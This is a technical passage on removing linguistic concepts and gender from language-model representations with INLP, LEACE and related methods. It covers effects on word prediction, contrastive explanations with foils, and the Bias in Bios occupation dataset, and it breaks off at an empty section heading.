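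This also weakens the conclusion that how well a probe predicts a property is unrelated to how much the model needs it. Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between the two across the six properties (p = 0.87), but dependency labels had both the lowest probe accuracy and the largest drop. Without them, the rank correlation is 0.6. Five properties are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe's success does not imply that the model uses the property, since a single clear counterexample is enough.

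Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. They removed attention heads, the separate units within each attention module, instead of deleting directions. For each of five properties, they found the 96 heads, out of 144, that mattered most for extracting it, and ran the model without them. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.42 to between 7.04 and 7.64, depending on the property. But removing 96 random heads already raised it to 6.94, so most of the damage was not specific to any property. Li and colleagues concluded that the ease of extracting a property does not reflect its importance, although their rankings of the properties by ease of extraction and by importance are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.7.

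Adding a direction to a model's representations can also test whether the model uses a concept it encodes. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight stages of training. The probes predicted their target almost perfectly from the earliest stage. Xun then pushed the representations along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, this changed the answer's score no more than pushing in a random direction. The standard push was small compared with the natural variation along the direction in the larger models, but Xun reports that stronger pushes also had no effect in these cases.

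### Words that depend on part of speech

An average over all words can hide large differences between them. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from masked words, accuracy on nouns fell from 42.9% to 34.3%, and on verbs from 46.7% to 35.0%. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. Random deletion did not reduce accuracy on determiners and reduced it on conjunctions by only five points.

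This pattern makes sense if BERT uses part of speech to narrow down its choice of words. Knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. The errors fit this explanation too. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, the edit changed BERT's predictions from "and" to "rotate", "of" to "say" and "a" to "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it.

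The detailed pattern is more convincing than the average drop, because general damage to the vectors would not obviously produce it. However, BERT often chose a noun or verb where a function word belonged, rather than becoming undecided between categories. The edit may therefore have moved the vectors towards nouns and verbs instead of removing the information about category.

### Reruns with smaller edits

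Because INLP deletes so many directions, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiments to compare it with two more exact methods, mean projection and LEACE. Both remove a concept by making its class means equal. They used the same BERT model and the three properties whose original data were available. For each method, they trained new probes to check the removal, measured word prediction, deleted an equal number of random directions, and restored the gold labels. The next table gives prediction accuracy for unmasked words, which was 94.12% before any edit.

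| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more harm than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech, so by the original rule there is no evidence that BERT uses either. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the first study, where accuracy was still 56% after random deletion. INLP removed 765 directions this time instead of 585. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors such as the starting weights of INLP's probes, and a conclusion about BERT should not depend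 on such factors.

Mean projection and LEACE deleted only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing the concept with either method always did more harm than the random control. These results still support the finding that the model uses part of speech, and they provide some evidence that it uses dependency labels. But the effects are much smaller. Removing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original study, compared with about 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original drop apparently came from damage that INLP did to other information.

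The other checks also mostly favour the smaller edits. Restoring the gold labels brought accuracy to almost 97% for all three properties, but only to 87% after INLP removed dependency labels. New probes for dependency labels and fine part of speech scored about three points above always guessing the most common label, so the removal was nearly complete. The losses were again concentrated in determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, though some of these categories seem to have contained only a handful of test words. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but say that repeated runs, mainly of INLP, gave similar results.

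Mean projection and LEACE still give different estimates of the size of the effect. For fine part of speech, the drop is 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. The two methods move the vectors to different places, so the output layer, whose weights are fixed, produces different predictions. LEACE changes the vectors less, which is a reason to prefer its estimate, though that estimate could still be wrong.

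The reruns also reveal a weakness in the random control. INLP's directions overlap, so deleting 738 of them in the experiments with masked words reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so deleting 738 of them removes far more of the space. Matching the number of directions therefore makes the control too harsh a test for INLP. The control is too lenient a test for LEACE, because twelve random directions out of 768 carry little of what distinguishes one vector from another, and deleting them does almost nothing.

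*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies LEACE to negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT and measures how much closer together pairs of minimally different sentences move. Its control matches the energy of the deletion, roughly how much of the vectors' magnitude it removes. For negation at layer 11, the measure was 0.099, compared with 0.001 for the matched control, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the effect there. However, the experiment measures distances between representations, not changes in word predictions, and the removals passed only 8 of 11 tests of whether they affected the intended concept alone.

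A more exact removal method can also change where in the model a concept seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted words. Removal with LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions to LEACE's 17, had its largest effect at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

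Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect for unmasked words at layer 11, even though they used INLP. They subtracted the damage done by deleting an equal number of random directions, whereas the random control in the rerun deleted only 18. The peak at layer 6 may therefore show where BERT is most sensitive to losing hundreds of dimensions. The peak at layer 11 also needs some caution, since later layers can rebuild a concept and an edit near the end leaves fewer layers to do so. For masked words, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the layer with the largest effect also depends on the task.

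### Removing a concept at every layer

To stop later layers from using a concept that they have rebuilt, one can remove it again at each layer. Belrose and colleagues call this *concept scrubbing*. It was impractical with INLP, because the damage accumulates over the layers until the model produces gibberish. With LEACE it works as follows:

1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
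2. Edit those vectors and run the layer on the edited versions.
3. Fit LEACE again to the vectors that come out, edit them, and continue through the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes what the next layer receives. Projections fitted to the unedited model might miss the concept in the edited one.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from Pythia and Meta's LLaMA models, which predict the next token. They labelled the text automatically, fitted the edits on about four million tokens, and tested them on about four million more. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at every layer. They also tried SAL (spectral attribute removal), which uses an orthogonal projection to delete the same directions as LEACE but does not adjust for correlations between features.

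The scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text with the model's predictions. Lower is better, and each additional bit means that the model gives the correct text half as much probability per byte. The last column shows a baseline that uses only the frequency of each token.

| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
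|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised its loss by about one bit per byte. Over six bytes, the length of a five-letter word and a space, that makes the correct text about 75 times less probable. Random deletion made no difference. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech.

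The size of the effect depends on the method used to remove the concept. SAL and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in where they leave the edited vectors, yet for LLaMA 7B the increase was about two and a half times as large with SAL as with LEACE. Belrose and colleagues point out that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech. LEACE could also lead to an overestimate, because although it makes the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness, that edit may change more than the concept.

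The Pythia results illustrate this worry. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 12B scored 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of the baseline that ignores context. A predictor that lacked only part of speech could still use the topic and the preceding words, or at worst fall back on token frequencies, so it should do no worse than the baseline. Either the edits destroyed other information too, or the later layers processed the edited vectors incorrectly and produced confident errors, which this score penalizes heavily. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline and all three LLaMA models did better, so how much scrubbing harms prediction seems to vary by model family.

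Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on narrower concepts than part of speech. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran such tests on small transformers they had trained from scratch to translate English into Japanese or logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences attached such phrases elsewhere, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

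In a test of phrases that modify indirect objects, a translation model got 47% of new sentences exactly right, and a subnetwork selected from its weights got 91%. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. Removing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects did less harm, so Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork partly uses a shortcut that does not depend on this structure. In a related test with phrases that modify subjects, removing the information about direct objects improved accuracy considerably. Improved accuracy after a concept is removed can therefore also be evidence that the model was using it.

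Kumon and Yanaka also checked the edits with new linear probes. After most of the removals, the probe mislabeled at least one word in every test sentence. This is weak evidence of removal, because the probe could still have labeled most words correctly. Their more informative check looked for other damage by measuring a probe's accuracy at translating single words, which requires no syntax. After they removed phrase structure, accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full model, but from 88.0% to 81.2% in one of the subnetworks, so the removal sometimes did more damage to non-syntactic information.

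Scrubbing can also suggest that a model hardly uses a concept. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, removed the speaker's gender from every layer of two speech recognisers. On a set of audiobook recordings, the share of words transcribed wrongly rose from 2.76% to 2.77% for Wav2Vec2 and from 2.07% to 2.90% for HuBERT. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effects as slight in most cases, but HuBERT's errors increased by 40%. Without a random-direction control, one cannot tell whether this increase came from losing gender information or from editing every layer.

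### The inference as an argument

The conclusion that a model relies on a concept because removing the concept changes its predictions depends on four premises:

1. The edit removed the concept.
2. The edit removed nothing else.
3. The edited vector is a meaningful counterfactual: it represents the same input without the concept.
4. The change in the output reflects how the model ordinarily uses the concept.

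If all four hold, the edit resembles an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the change in the prediction is an effect of the concept.

New probes trained on the edited vectors can miss a concept that the rest of the model still uses in another form, so the experiment may underestimate the concept's importance. Barez and colleagues add that even when the removal succeeds, unchanged performance does not establish that a model made no use of the concept, since the model may have another copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer.

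Of the inference's premises, INLP most clearly violates the one that nothing else was lost, which usually makes a concept look more important than it is. The random control and the restored gold label both provide evidence about this premise, but not enough to establish whether it holds. A random deletion measures the harm done by an arbitrary edit, so it can't show how much INLP damaged features that correlate with the concept. Restoring the label shows what a retrained layer can do with the remaining information, which may be more than the original layer could.

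The premise about counterfactuals is harder to test because it is not always clear what the edited vector should represent. Every word in a sentence has a part of speech, and the average position that LEACE gives to all parts of speech may not match any real word's representation. When BERT replaces "and" with "rotate", it may be responding to a vector that resembles a verb more than a word with no part of speech.

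Even a sensible counterfactual vector might be unlike anything the model processed in training. The model's later layers could then respond in ways they never do to ordinary text, and a large change in the output would show how the model handles strange inputs rather than how it normally uses the concept. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B scored worse than a baseline without any context, which is hard to explain if all four premises hold.

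## Why one prediction rather than another: the contrastive projection

A fall in accuracy shows that removing a concept made a model worse, but not which choices the concept had influenced. Part of speech could matter when BERT chooses "and" over "rotate" but not when it chooses "and" over "but". Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove the concept with INLP, keep only the part of the representation that separates the model's prediction (the fact) from an alternative (the foil), and measure how much the model's preference between the two changes.

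### The direction that separates two outputs

Let $w_a$ be the output weight vector of the fact and $w_b$ that of the foil. Their logits are $w_a \cdot h$ and $w_b \cdot h$, so the logit margin is

$$w_a \cdot h - w_b \cdot h = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h = u \cdot h$$

The vector $u = w_a - w_b$ is the *contrastive direction*. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the model gives the fact a higher probability than the foil exactly when $u \cdot h$ is positive.

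The contrastive projection keeps the component of $h$ along $u$ and discards the rest:

$$C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

The discarded part, $v = h - C(h)$, is perpendicular to $u$, so $u \cdot v = 0$ and $w_a \cdot v = w_b \cdot v$. It therefore changes both logits by the same amount and does not affect which output has the higher logit.

We can see this in the two-coordinate example used earlier to compare removal methods, where the plural word is $h = (2, 1)$. If the fact has weights $(1, 0)$ and the foil has weights $(0, 0.5)$, then $u = (1, -0.5)$, the logits are 2 and 0.5, and the margin is 1.5. The projection moves $h$ to $(1.2, -0.6)$, where the logits are 1.2 and $-0.3$ and the margin is still 1.5. The discarded part, $(0.8, 1.6)$, had added 0.8 to each logit.

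### Measuring a change of preference

Jacovi and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention by how much it lowers the fact's probability, counting only the fact and the foil. If $p$ stands for the model's probabilities before the intervention and $q$ for those after it, the measure is

$$\delta = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} - \frac{q_a}{q_a + q_b}$$

The value of $\delta$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and is positive if the intervention weakened the preference for the fact. One can hold the foil fixed and rank possible causes by $\delta$, or hold the cause fixed and rank the foils.

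Because $p_b/p_a = e^{-u \cdot h}$, each of the two fractions is a logistic function of the margin:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u \cdot h}} = \sigma(u \cdot h)$$

If $\tilde h$ is the representation after concept removal, then $\delta = \sigma(u \cdot h) - \sigma(u \cdot \tilde h)$.

Projecting $\tilde h$ onto $u$ does not change the measure $\delta$, because the projected vector has the same dot product with $u$ as $\tilde h$ does. The contrast comes from $\delta$ itself, which depends only on the outputs for the fact and the foil. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the projection alone cannot change $\delta$, and the same algebra holds when the projection follows concept removal.

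The redundancy depends on the order of the two steps. In the example, deleting the first coordinate of $(2, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$, which has a margin of $-0.5$ whether or not one then projects it. Projecting first and then deleting the first coordinate gives $(0, -0.6)$, which has a margin of 0.3. Concept removal should come first because researchers fit it to ordinary representations, not projected ones.

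The logistic function also affects how foils rank. If the margin falls from 1 to $-1$, $\delta$ is 0.46, but if it falls by the same amount from 8 to 6, $\delta$ is only 0.002. The measure therefore favours foils that the model already scored close to the fact. This is sensible for explaining what decided a close prediction but misleading for judging how much a concept contributed, where the change in the margin itself is a better measure.

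### What the projection changes

The projection does affect the other outputs. Suppose the example has a third output with weights $(0, 1)$. The projection lowers its logit from 1 to $-0.6$ and its probability from 23% to 12%, while the fact remains about 4.5 times as probable as the foil.

Jacovi and colleagues used such changes to measure how much of a decision depends on a single contrast. They applied only the contrastive projection in a classifier that assigns biographies to 27 occupations. They then compared the model's full set of probabilities before and after by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. A small sum means that the component along $u$ is nearly enough to reproduce the prediction.

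For biographies that the model classified as attorney, the divergence was 2.195 with paralegal as the foil and 0.528 with DJ. For predicted paralegals, it was 4.680 with attorney as the foil and 0.779 with surgeon. The geometry suggests that the divergence is higher between attorney and paralegal because both do legal work. Whatever their weight vectors share for that reason cancels in $u$, so the projected vector loses the evidence that the person works in law. That evidence remains when DJ is the foil. A low divergence means only that this direction retains most of what the output layer needs, not that the model compares attorneys with DJs when it processes a biography.

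### How a concept changes a margin

Suppose that removing a concept means deleting one direction $r$, of length 1, with an orthogonal projection. The edited vector is $\tilde h = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$, and its margin is

$$u \cdot \tilde h = u \cdot h - (u \cdot r)(r \cdot h)$$

The change in the margin is the product of two factors. The factor $r \cdot h$ is the amount of the deleted direction in this input, and $u \cdot r$ is how much the weights of the fact and the foil differ along that direction. If $u \cdot r$ is zero, the removal cannot change the margin, even if it changes both logits a great deal. The concept of a medical workplace can therefore help explain why a model predicts dentist rather than accountant without helping to explain why it predicts dentist rather than surgeon.

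LEACE has a similar formula. For a concept with two values, it lowers the margin by

$$(u \cdot c)\,\frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot c}$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the representation and the concept, $w$ is the weight vector of the least-squares probe, and $\mu$ is the mean representation. The contrast must now be aligned with $c$, and the probe determines the amount.

In the two-coordinate example the concept is grammatical number, $c$ is $(1, 0)$ and $w$ is $(1, -1)$. The removal methods give quite different answers for the same word and the same contrast:

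| Edit | Edited vector | Margin | Fact's share of the two probabilities | Effect $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.818 | – |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| INLP, both rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.318 |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.440 |

Mean projection, which deletes $(1, 0)$ orthogonally, gives an estimate more than twice as large as LEACE's. It also switches the model's preference from the fact to the foil, whereas after LEACE the model still prefers the fact.

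LEACE gives the right answer in this example, where the probe recovers number perfectly. The margin is $Z + X_2/2$, so number contributes 1 to it for this word. LEACE removes 1 from the margin, while mean projection removes 2.

A more general reason to distrust the orthogonal estimate is that orthogonal projection depends on the angles between the model's vectors, which the model's predictions do not determine. As Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, one can multiply all the representations by an invertible matrix and change the output weights to compensate, without changing any prediction.

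Rewriting the example in the coordinates $(X_1 - X_2,\ X_2)$ shows the effect. The word becomes $(1, 1)$, the contrastive direction becomes $(1, 0.5)$, and the margin is still 1.5. The class means still differ only along the first axis, so mean projection moves the word to $(0, 1)$. The margin is now 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.195, the same as with LEACE. The model makes identical predictions in both coordinate systems, yet the effect that mean projection attributes to number has fallen by more than half. LEACE gives 0.195 in both, and would do so in any other coordinates related to these by an invertible matrix. The two methods agree in the new coordinates because these have zero mean and unit variance and are uncorrelated, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's direction is the same edit as LEACE under that condition.

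This is relevant to the experiments of Jacovi and colleagues because they use INLP, which relies on orthogonal projections. Their results are better evidence about which foils a concept matters for than about how much it matters.

### A test with planted words

Jacovi and colleagues first checked that the measure could find a cause they had planted. They trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on MultiNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

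They began every hypothesis with a word that showed whether it belonged to one chosen class of the three. In one version, hypotheses in the entailment class began with "Indeed," and all others with "Though,". The word could help a model tell entailment from the other two classes, but not contradiction from neutral. They hid it in 10% of the training examples so that the model would be used to sentences without it. The trained models scored above 97%, which suggests that they relied on the planted word.

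The researchers then hid each word of a hypothesis in turn and ranked the words by $\delta$. The planted word should rank first if the marked class is the fact or the foil, but not otherwise. The ranking was as expected in 98.45% of cases when the marked class was entailment, 96.9% when it was contradiction and 96.1% when it was neutral.

The measure also ranked the foils correctly. With entailment marked, hiding the planted word lowered the model's preference for neutral by 0.101 when entailment was the foil, but by only 0.002 when contradiction was. These results support the measure, but they provide no evidence about concept removal, because the intervention hid a word in the text rather than editing a vector.

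### Word overlap in inference

Models trained on inference data often take shortcuts, such as predicting entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Jacovi and colleagues defined *overlap* as a concept that is present if every content word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, in any order. Overlap was present in 5.7% of the MultiNLI test examples. The model classified 64.4% of these as entailment, 29.2% as contradiction and 6.3% as neutral.

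Removing overlap with INLP reduced the preference for entailment by 0.433 when the foil was neutral and by 0.006 when the foil was contradiction. So overlap helps explain why the model predicts entailment rather than neutral, but hardly explains why it predicts entailment rather than contradiction. This fits the data, since a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words can easily contradict it ("the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog") but seldom adds new information. A measure without a foil would have missed this difference. General damage from INLP would not easily explain it, because the damage would have to reduce one preference sharply and leave the other almost unchanged.

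Another experiment had a less clear result. Models can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, so Jacovi and colleagues labelled each example by whether a model that received only the hypothesis had got it right, and removed that label as a concept. On MultiNLI, the preference for entailment barely changed ($-0.005$ against contradiction and $-0.031$ against neutral). On SNLI, an older dataset in which the answer is easier to guess from the hypothesis, it fell by 0.505 and 0.463. The effect on SNLI is almost the same for both foils, so it does not help explain either contrast specifically. The label is also an odd concept because it records whether another model succeeded, not a property that one could point to in a sentence.

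To test negation, they rewrote 180 hypotheses so that each contained a negation but kept its meaning, for example changing "The street is crowded" to "The street is not empty". On average, this moved the model towards contradiction by 0.195 relative to entailment and by 0.051 relative to neutral. The model apparently treats words like "not" as evidence of contradiction even when the sentence's meaning has not changed.

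### Gender and occupations

For the biographies, Jacovi and colleagues again used RoBERTa-large as the classifier, which had an accuracy of 87.5%. They removed the concept of gender with INLP and looked for the pairs of occupations whose contrast changed most. The table lists the five largest effects and the share of men in each occupation in the data.

| Fact | Foil | Effect $\delta$ | Which gender favours the fact |
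|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal (9% men) | Attorney (62%) | 0.804 | Female |
| Professor (55%) | Teacher (41%) | 0.225 | Male |
| Accountant (63%) | Psychologist (37%) | 0.108 | Male |
| Nurse (9%) | Physician (47%) | 0.084 | Female |
| Teacher (41%) | Poet (53%) | 0.072 | Female |

In all five pairs, the gender that favours the fact has the larger share in that occupation. Most of the pairs also involve similar work, and Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the model uses gender to separate occupations that are otherwise alike. This is plausible, but the logistic function would favour such pairs anyway, because similar occupations tend to have small margins.

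The last column could not come from $\delta$, because the sign of $\delta$ shows whether the gender information in a given biography favoured the fact, but not which gender favours it. In the formula for the change in the margin, $(u \cdot r)(r \cdot h)$, let $r$ point towards "male", so that $r \cdot h$ is positive for men and negative for women. For paralegal over attorney, $u \cdot r$ is negative. The product is then positive for a woman's biography, so removing gender lowers the margin, and negative for a man's, so removing gender raises it. To find which gender favours the fact, Jacovi and colleagues took the sign of the cosine between $u$ and a vector for the removed concept. This sign depends only on $u \cdot r$. INLP usually deletes several directions, so using a single vector simplifies what the edit did.

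The effect for paralegals is suspiciously large. The fact's share of the two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so after a fall of 0.804 it averaged less than 0.2. The model now strongly preferred attorney for people it had classified as paralegals. When Jacovi and colleagues hid names and pronouns instead, the preference for paralegal over attorney fell by only 0.105. For nurse over physician, the falls were 0.084 with INLP and 0.035 with hidden words. Hiding words may underestimate gender's effect because other clues to gender remain, while INLP may overestimate it because it also deletes other information. There was no random-direction control to show by how much INLP overestimates the effect, if it does. Both interventions identified attorney as the most important foil for paralegal.

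### Whether the foil changes the answer

A foil adds little if the explanation stays the same whichever foil one names. Jacovi and colleagues give an example where the explanation changes. The model classified a biography as physician, although the correct label was surgeon. The text describes a top medicine student who falls into despair after a patient dies. Without a foil, the most important pair of words was "top medicine". With surgeon as the foil, it was "patients died", which makes sense because surgeons study medicine too.

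They chose such examples by hand, and a larger comparison found less difference. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, trained classifiers on biographies from five medical occupations and scored how much each word contributed to the fact's logit and to the logit margin. For RoBERTa, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.88 and 0.93, depending on model size. It was lower for GPT-2 (0.74 to 0.78) and much lower for T5 (0.38 to 0.62), which generates its answer as text.

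Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that explained an occupation. People marked about eight words when the question had no foil and four when it had one, but word choices agreed about as well across the two conditions as they did between people in the same condition. For RoBERTa, explanations with and without a foil were more alike when the model's confidence in its answer was higher. Naming a foil therefore seems most useful when confidence is low, and perhaps also when there are many possible outputs, though a test with five occupations could not show the latter.

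### Attributing the margin directly

Since the projection adds nothing to $\delta$, one can drop it and divide the margin itself among concepts. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do this for a classifier of photographs. Their method has three steps:

1. Approximate the representation as a sum of concept directions, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, where $a_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the image. An algorithm finds the directions without labels, and people then look at example images to interpret them.
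2. Write the margin between the fact and the foil as a function of the amounts.
3. Start with every amount at zero, raise them all in proportion to their actual values, and add up how much of the change in the margin each concept accounts for.

If only the linear output step follows the representation, the slope of the margin is constant and the score of concept $i$ is $a_i\,(u \cdot d_i)$. As in the deletion formula, this is the amount of the concept times its alignment with the contrast. The sign of the score shows whether the concept favours the fact or the foil in this image. The score also splits into the concept's effects on the fact's logit and on the foil's, which $\delta$ cannot separate.

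Visser and colleagues illustrate the split with beagles and English foxhounds, which the classifier often confuses. Several concepts that strongly raised the logit for beagle also raised the logit for foxhound, so much of their effect cancelled in the margin. One of the ten concepts found in beagle images shifted the margin towards foxhound on balance. More of the concepts clearly supported beagle when the foil was Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with beagles less often. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting the two highest-ranked concepts moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting two random concepts.

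This approach avoids the distortion from the logistic function, but its results still depend on how we split the vector. In the two-coordinate example, we can split $(2, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ for number and $(1, 1)$ for the other feature. These contribute 1 and 0.5 to the margin, which agrees with LEACE. If we split the vector along the axes instead, into $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the contributions are 2 and $-0.5$, which agrees with mean projection. Visser and colleagues tested the method only on images. Because their concepts have no labels, we also cannot use the method as it stands to ask about a concept chosen in advance, such as grammatical number.

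### Two candidate next words

The same algebra applies to outputs other than occupations. A model that predicts the next word also has a weight vector for each output, so the contrastive direction for "queen" rather than "king" is $u = w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}$. Removing a concept from the final representation changes the margin between the two words by the same formula as before.

Park and colleagues add the condition that differences between output weights, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point the same way, so one direction covers many pairs of words. Given that the next word is one of such a pair, the log-odds of the feminine word are then a positive multiple of the representation's dot product with the shared direction. Removing this direction by orthogonal projection makes all these log-odds zero, so the model gives "king" and "queen" equal probability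 in every context. A probe for gender may point in a somewhat different direction because it also picks up correlated features.

Researchers have mostly used the margin between two words' scores to find out which parts of the input matter. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, compute how sensitive this margin is to each input token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) instead calculates how much each input token adds to each word's logit, then subtracts the token's contribution to one word from its contribution to the other.

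Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, study mistakes that models make on ordinary benchmarks by tracing the same margin back through all the layers to the input. In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, and a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The fact is the comma and the foil is "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted strongly against the comma, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but it did not in Qwen3-0.6B.

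Choosing a foil is harder for words than for occupations, because most of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are irrelevant. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if replacing the mistaken token with it led to a correct answer. They also required a logit margin above 1, partly because rounding errors alone can shift logits by about 0.5. They found suitable pairs for between 17% and 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. When they tried three other foils for each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same, so the choice of foil may not matter much as long as it is reasonable.

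With a large vocabulary, $\delta$ can also make an unimportant contrast look important. If the fact has a probability of 0.1% and the foil 0.01%, the fact's share of their combined probability is 91%, even though the model will almost certainly produce neither. The ordinary probabilities are therefore worth reporting too.

### One foil and the last layer

The contrastive direction compares the fact with a single foil, but a classifier with 27 occupations has 26 possible foils for each prediction. Jacovi and colleagues suggest projecting onto a space that covers several foils at once, but leave this to future work.

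In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define a contrastive explanation without naming a foil, as a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction to anything else. This can reveal that two concepts matter only in combination, which testing one concept at a time would miss. But it explains why the model made this prediction rather than any other, which could be a poor explanation for someone with a particular alternative in mind.

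The other restriction is that $u$ consists of output weights, which act only on the final representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers often cite theorems about output weights, including those of Park and colleagues, to support claims about earlier layers that the theorems do not cover. One can still remove a concept at an earlier layer, run the rest of the model and calculate $\delta$, which depends only on the two probabilities. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the product $(u \cdot r)(r \cdot h)$ no longer gives the change in the margin, and a concept direction perpendicular to $u$ may still affect the choice between the fact and the foil.

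## Removing gender from models that judge people's occupations

Jacovi and colleagues took the biographies from Bias in Bios, now the standard dataset for testing whether gender can be removed from a classifier. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it for their 2019 paper of the same name, to study what might go wrong if recruiters used software to work out people's occupations from their online profiles.

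### Biographies and true positive rates

The dataset contains 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They were found by searching a large web crawl for lines that begin with a name, "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". Each biography's first sentence gives the correct occupation, which the classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. The gender label comes from the pronouns.

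A classifier can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about women than about men in the same job. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore compare *true positive rates*. For nurses, the true positive rate for women is the share of female nurses whom the classifier identifies as nurses. If $Y$ is a person's occupation and $\hat Y$ the prediction, the gap for occupation $y$ is

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman},\ Y = y) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man},\ Y = y)$$

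A classifier that only checks which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of about $-0.165$. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would find a smaller share of women than the profession contains. Across occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.85.

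When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" from the text and trained new classifiers, overall accuracy hardly changed and the gaps shrank, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. A neural network trained on the edited text placed more attention on words like "women" than one trained on the full text, which suggests that it used them as substitutes for the missing pronouns.

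### The results of INLP and LEACE

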